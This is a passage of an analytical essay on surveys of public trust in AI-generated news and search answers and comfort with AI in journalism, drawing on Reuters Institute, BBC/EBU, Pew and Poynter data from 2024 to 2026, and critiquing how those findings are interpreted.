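An opinion survey can measure whether people trust AI answers, but not whether they should. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, studied the quality of the answers themselves. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

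Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Yet among people who had heard of each assistant, trust in Gemini was almost as high as trust in ChatGPT. People's trust doesn't seem to be based on this kind of performance.

The test has limits too. The broadcasters that ran it compete with these products for audiences, a missing attribution is not a false statement, and companies have since replaced the models involved. It also covered only chatbots answering questions about the news, so the 45% can't be applied to Google's summaries on other topics, such as cooking.

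Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Users can only report the errors they notice, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors there are.

### The 2026 results

Simon reports that 57% of respondents in the 2026 survey had seen or engaged with AI-generated search answers in the past week, compared with 54% a year earlier. The 57% may be an average of all nine countries, in which case the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even if it covers only the original six, France could account for the whole rise. Fieldwork began about three weeks after Google launched AI-generated search answers there, and an 18-point increase in France alone would raise the six-country average by 3 points.

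A question about the past week also misses growth in how often people see these answers, because someone who saw one and someone who saw fifty both say yes. Pew asked Americans about frequency instead, and the share who said they see AI summaries often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in August 2026 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have got better at noticing them. The share who weren't sure fell from 13% to 9%, so better noticing probably explains part of the rise.

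Across the nine countries, 76% of people who used AI for advice trusted what it gave them, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions and 72% of those who used it for news. The gap between these figures and the 50% who trusted search answers in 2025 doesn't show that trust jumped. Search engines show AI answers to everyone, including people who dislike AI, while people who distrust a chatbot's advice mostly don't ask for it.

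When asked why they use AI, 64% chose getting a faster and easier answer and 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Simon takes this to mean that trust isn't central to why people rely on AI. But someone who finds AI quicker than a search engine and just as reliable would have no reason to choose the reliability option. Most users could well think AI's speed is useful only if its answers are reliable.

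According to Giglietto's summary of the Reuters Institute report, people who know more about AI have heard of more AI tools. But among people who are similarly aware of these tools, those who know more about AI use and trust it slightly less. The summary attributes this to their knowledge of AI's limitations.

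## What people expected AI to do to journalism and society

Half of those who saw AI-generated search answers in 2025 trusted them, but far fewer people wanted AI to make their news. Simon and colleagues asked how comfortable respondents were using news produced in four ways. The figures below are six-country averages that combine the respondents who were very or somewhat comfortable.

| How the news is made | Comfortable in 2025 | Change since 2024, in points |
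|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | −2 |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 0 |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% | +2 |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% | +4 |

The Reuters Institute calls the difference in people's comfort with AI-led and human-led news the "comfort gap" and finds that it widened slightly. The gap between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by humans grew from 44 points to 50, while the gap between the two options that mix AI and human work grew only from 20 to 22. Most of the growth came from people feeling more comfortable with journalists, not less comfortable with AI. The gap exists in all six countries and is largest in the UK and Denmark and smallest in Japan and Argentina.

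Only 62% were comfortable even with news made without AI, which makes the 12% who were comfortable with AI-made news look a little less dismal. Some of the other 88% presumably have no strong view. In a US survey by the University of Minnesota and the journalism institute Poynter, nearly half said they didn't want news from generative AI, and 20% said publishers shouldn't use AI at all, Poynter (2025) reported. The survey covered 1,128 people in early March, according to Futurism. Its questions differed from the Reuters Institute's, but it suggests that firm opponents of AI-made news are closer to half of Americans than to nine in ten.

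### Which newsroom tasks people would leave to AI

The Reuters Institute also asked people about specific tasks "being done mostly by artificial intelligence with some human oversight", and how often they think the news media already work this way. The table shows eight of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Comfortable, 2024 | Comfortable, 2025 | Think it happens always or often, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
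| Editing spelling and grammar | 53% | 55% | 43% | 51% |
| Translation | 51% | 53% | 43% | 49% |
| Writing a headline | 38% | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| Making a generic illustration | 35% | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Writing the text of an article | 31% | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| Rewriting an article for different people | 29% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Making a realistic image when there is no photograph | 27% | 26% | 28% | 32% |
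| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 20% | 19% | 17% | 20% |

People are more comfortable with AI working in the background than with AI they would see or hear. But their answers about specific tasks don't fit well with their answers to the general question. While 33% were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under some human oversight, only 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, which is nearly the same thing. And 55% would let AI do most of the proofreading, but only 43% were comfortable with a journalist getting "some help from AI". Many people probably take that phrase to mean something more drastic than proofreading. A publisher who wants to know how readers would react to a particular practice will learn more from the questions about tasks.

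Simon and colleagues call it a "positive finding" that people think journalists use AI mostly for the tasks the public is comfortable with. The rankings of tasks by perceived AI use and by comfort do match closely, but belief in AI use has grown faster than comfort with it. In 2024, making realistic images was the only task for which more people thought journalists regularly used AI than were comfortable with it, and the gap was one point. By 2025 this was true of all five of the least popular tasks. Most of the gaps were about one point, but the gap for realistic images had grown to 6 points.

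### Cheaper, faster and less trustworthy

Respondents also compared news made mostly by AI, with some human oversight, to news made entirely by a journalist. For each quality, the net score is the share who expected AI-made news to have more of it minus the share who expected less. AI-made news scored +39 for being cheaper to make, +22 for being up to date, +12 for being easy to understand and +8 for being informative. Scores were close to zero for being entertaining (+2), unbiased (+1) and accurate (−2). People expected AI-made news to be less distinctive (−4), relevant (−5) and transparent (−8), and above all less trustworthy (−19).

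The authors conclude that, to some extent, people think AI will benefit publishers more than readers. Lower costs do benefit publishers first, but the next two highest scores were for fresher and clearer news, which benefits readers. A fairer reading is that people expect AI-made news to be more convenient but harder to rely on.

Trustworthiness scored surprisingly far below accuracy. If people distrusted AI-made news mainly because they expected more mistakes, accuracy should have scored nearly as badly. Respondents may want someone to hold responsible when a story is wrong, or they may doubt a publisher's motives for replacing its reporters. The survey didn't cover their reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

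### Who believes that journalists check AI's work

News organisations often promise that a person will check AI output. In 2025, 33% of respondents thought human editors always or often do this before publication, 31% said sometimes, and 17% didn't know. The share who said always or often was highest in Argentina (44%) and Japan (42%) and lowest in the UK (25%).

The report mentions a 3-point fall in the US since 2024 and 3-point rises in Japan and Argentina. In a single country, 3 points is about the largest change that chance could easily produce, so none of these shifts is good evidence that opinion moved. Denmark's 6-point rise is stronger evidence. The report suggests that Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI may explain it, which is plausible but untested.

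Few respondents have seen a newsroom at work, so their answers partly reflect what they think of journalists. Among people who strongly trust the news in their country, 57% thought journalists regularly check AI's work. The figure falls to 40% among those who somewhat trust the news, 27% among those who are neutral, 25% among those who somewhat distrust it and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. Someone who already thinks journalists are careless has little reason to believe a promise that they check AI's work carefully.

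### Labels and the advice to publishers

Publishers can also label stories made with AI. In 2025, 19% of respondents said they see such labels daily and another 9% weekly, although 77% use news every day. The share who said they see labels daily ranged from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan. These figures depend on people noticing labels and remembering where they saw them, and some may have counted labels on social media posts unrelated to journalism.

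Most people (60%) had not come across any of four AI features on a news site or app in the past week. The most common were bullet-point summaries (19%) and chatbots that answer questions about the news (16%), followed by AI-made audio (14%) and video (11%) versions of articles. About 15% said they always or often suspect that an unlabelled story was made with AI. This share was by far the highest in Argentina (30%) and lowest in the UK and Denmark (8% each).

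In 2026, 24% of respondents across nine countries had seen an AI label in the past week and 20% had seen a bullet-point summary, according to Simon. The figure for labels probably doesn't show a real decline from 2025, when 28% said they see them at least weekly, because the 2025 survey asked how often people see labels and its average covered three fewer countries.

Simon and colleagues advise publishers to communicate their AI policies clearly. They also see an opening for outlets that invest in original reporting and professional editing while using AI behind the scenes, noting that 43% of people expect large differences in how responsibly news outlets will use AI, compared with 28% who expect small ones. This is encouraging for careful publishers only if readers can tell which outlets are careful, and the survey question doesn't show that they can. The case for such an opening is weaker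 in France, where opinion was evenly split.

The authors also warn that transparency measures may not be enough on their own, and this warning deserves more weight than the advice. A majority of Americans in the Minnesota and Poynter survey said disclosure is essential when news organisations use AI, according to the Hubbard School of Journalism's *Americans remain skeptical of AI in their news diet, MJC/Poynter study finds*. But since people expect AI-made news to be less trustworthy, a label could well lower trust in the story it appears on, even if consistent openness helps the publisher in the long run.

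People in Japan and Argentina report seeing the most AI labels and are the most likely to believe that journalists regularly check AI output, while the UK is lowest on both. This doesn't settle whether labels reassure people, because Japanese and Argentinian respondents are also more positive about AI on most of the survey's questions. Danes report seeing fewer labels than the French or Americans, yet about 35% of them believe journalists check regularly, compared with 27% in France and the US. A proper test would randomly show people the same article with or without a label and compare how much they trust it.

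### Which institutions people want to use AI

The survey asked respondents how often they thought twelve groups already use generative AI. On average across the groups, 41% said always or often. The figures were highest for social media companies (68%), search engine companies (67%) and news media (51%). The figure for "ordinary people" was 36%.

Simon and colleagues compare that 36% with the 34% who used an AI tool weekly and call the public's judgement of other people's use "pretty good". But the 34% is the share of people who use AI each week, while the 36% is the share who think others use it "always" or "often". If everyone knew that exactly a third of the public used AI every week, most might reasonably answer "sometimes", and hardly anyone would say "always" or "often". The same comparison would then make a perfectly informed public look badly mistaken. A direct test would ask respondents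 how many adults out of 100 use AI each week.

The survey then asked respondents whether each group's use of AI would make their own experience of dealing with that group better or worse. Averaged over all the groups, 29% said better and 22% said worse.

| Group using AI | Net score, better minus worse |
|---|---|
| Search engine companies | +26 |
| Scientists | +22 |
| Healthcare professionals | +18 |
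| Retailers | +15 |
| Social media companies | +9 |
| Ordinary people | +8 |
| Banks and other financial institutions | +6 |
| Military | +5 |
| Law enforcement | +3 |
| News media | −3 |
| National government | −6 |
| Politicians and political parties | −13 |

These scores probably reflect people's views of the groups as much as their views of AI. Scientists and doctors rank near the top and politicians at the bottom, roughly as they would if the question were about whom people respect. Few respondents can know how their government uses AI, and the authors acknowledge that many will rely on impressions from the media and popular culture. Search engines are an exception, because most people had recently seen what AI does in search.

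### Own life and society

Respondents were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. On each question, some answered "neither better nor worse" or "don't know".

| Country | Own life better | Own life worse | Society better | Society worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49% | 11% | 46% | 25% |
| Japan | 37% | 10% | 42% | 13% |
| Denmark | 31% | 17% | 36% | 25% |
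| US | 33% | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| France | 24% | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| UK | 24% | 30% | 20% | 49% |
| Six-country average | 33% | 19% | 32% | 33% |

Optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on society were evenly split on average across countries, but not within any single country. Pessimists led by 12 points in the US, 21 in France and 29 in the UK, while optimists led by 11 in Denmark, 21 in Argentina and 29 in Japan. Danish and Japanese respondents were about as hopeful for society as for themselves, so greater fear for society was not universal.

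Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between 2024 and 2025. The share who expected it to make society better fell 6 points, and the share who expected it to make society worse rose 7. Both changes are about twice the size that chance could easily produce in one country. The Hubbard School of Journalism reports that in the Minnesota and Poynter survey a few months earlier, more than a third of Americans felt fearful about AI and 23% felt hopeful. The two surveys asked different questions, but both found clearly more worry than hope.

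Part of the American swing may come from the 2024 sample. If careless respondents inflated that year's figure for weekly AI use by 7 points, and those same respondents all said AI would make society better, removing them would lower the 2024 figure for "better" from 36% to about 31%. That would account for most of the fall in optimism. But the figure for "worse" would rise only from 35% to about 38%, still short of the 42% in 2025, so some real growth in pessimism remains even on an assumption that favors the sampling explanation.

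### Explanations the survey did not test

Simon and colleagues write that pessimism about society is "no doubt" partly about how social media, search and other technology companies use AI, and probably also about how governments and politicians use it. Their data fit the explanation about governments and politicians but fit the one about technology companies badly, since search companies had the best net score of all and social media companies had a positive one. People may like AI in their search results and still worry about what the companies will do to society, but Simon and colleagues don't show that the people who worry about these companies are the ones who are pessimistic.

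The explanation also fits the change in the US only if Americans came to worry more about these groups after spring 2024, and distrust of politicians was already common by then. The Institute set quotas for political leaning, so it could at least check whether the change came mainly from one side of the political spectrum.

Women were less optimistic than men about AI. Across the six countries, 30% of women and 36% of men expected it to improve their own lives. When asked about society, 29% of women expected AI to make it better and 34% expected AI to make it worse, while 36% of men expected better and 30% expected worse. The report says this gap probably reflects the growing number of gendered forms of harm that AI has contributed to.

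If that were the main reason, women should be more likely than men to expect AI to harm them personally, but similar shares of women (20%) and men (19%) expected their own lives to get worse. Women were more likely to expect no change or to be unsure. Harms that mostly affect other women could still make women more pessimistic about society. Differences in how much men and women use AI could also explain the pattern, and comparing men and women who use it equally often would help separate the two explanations. People under 35 were more optimistic than older people about both their own lives and society, and they also use AI more.

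### The 2026 results

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 12% of respondents in 2026 were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. People in every country surveyed preferred human involvement, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. Giglietto, summarizing the Reuters Institute report, gives a figure of 67% for comfort with human-made news.

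If these figures are averages of all nine countries, they don't show that opinion changed. Comfort with human-made news could have stayed at 62% in the original six if it averaged 77% in Australia, Finland and Norway. An average of 15% in those three countries would likewise be enough to explain the fall from 21% to 19%. If the figures cover only the original six, the 5-point rise for human-made news is real, and the gap between the extremes has grown to 55 points.

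Comfort with fully AI-made news stayed about level while weekly use of AI rose from 34% to 51%. This is limited evidence that using AI doesn't make people keener on such news, because even a real effect could have barely changed the average. Suppose 20% of weekly users and 8% of everyone else were comfortable with AI-made news. The growth in use would then have raised the average by only 2 points, even if every new user had become as comfortable as the existing ones. People can also use AI and still want humans to make the news. Interviewees in a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, saw chatbots as a supplement to reporting, not a substitute, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

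Expectations for institutions followed much the same order as before. According to Giglietto's summary, the public was optimistic about AI use by scientists, healthcare and AI companies, and pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, news media and social media. Social media companies, however, had scored +9 in 2025. If their score in the original six countries had not changed, the three added countries would have had to average below −18 to make the nine-country figure negative, so a real decline or a change in the question is more likely.

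The 2026 survey also asked about the qualities people see in these institutions, and the summary attributes the pessimism to perceived dishonesty. This supports the view that people judge an institution's use of AI largely by what they think of the institution. It doesn't prove that perceived dishonesty causes the pessimism, because disliking politicians could lead someone both to call them dishonest and to expect the worst of their AI. The summary also describes a striking difference in optimism between heavy users of AI and people who never use it. Optimists are more likely to take up AI, and using it may also make people more optimistic. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start using AI to find out how much each effect matters.
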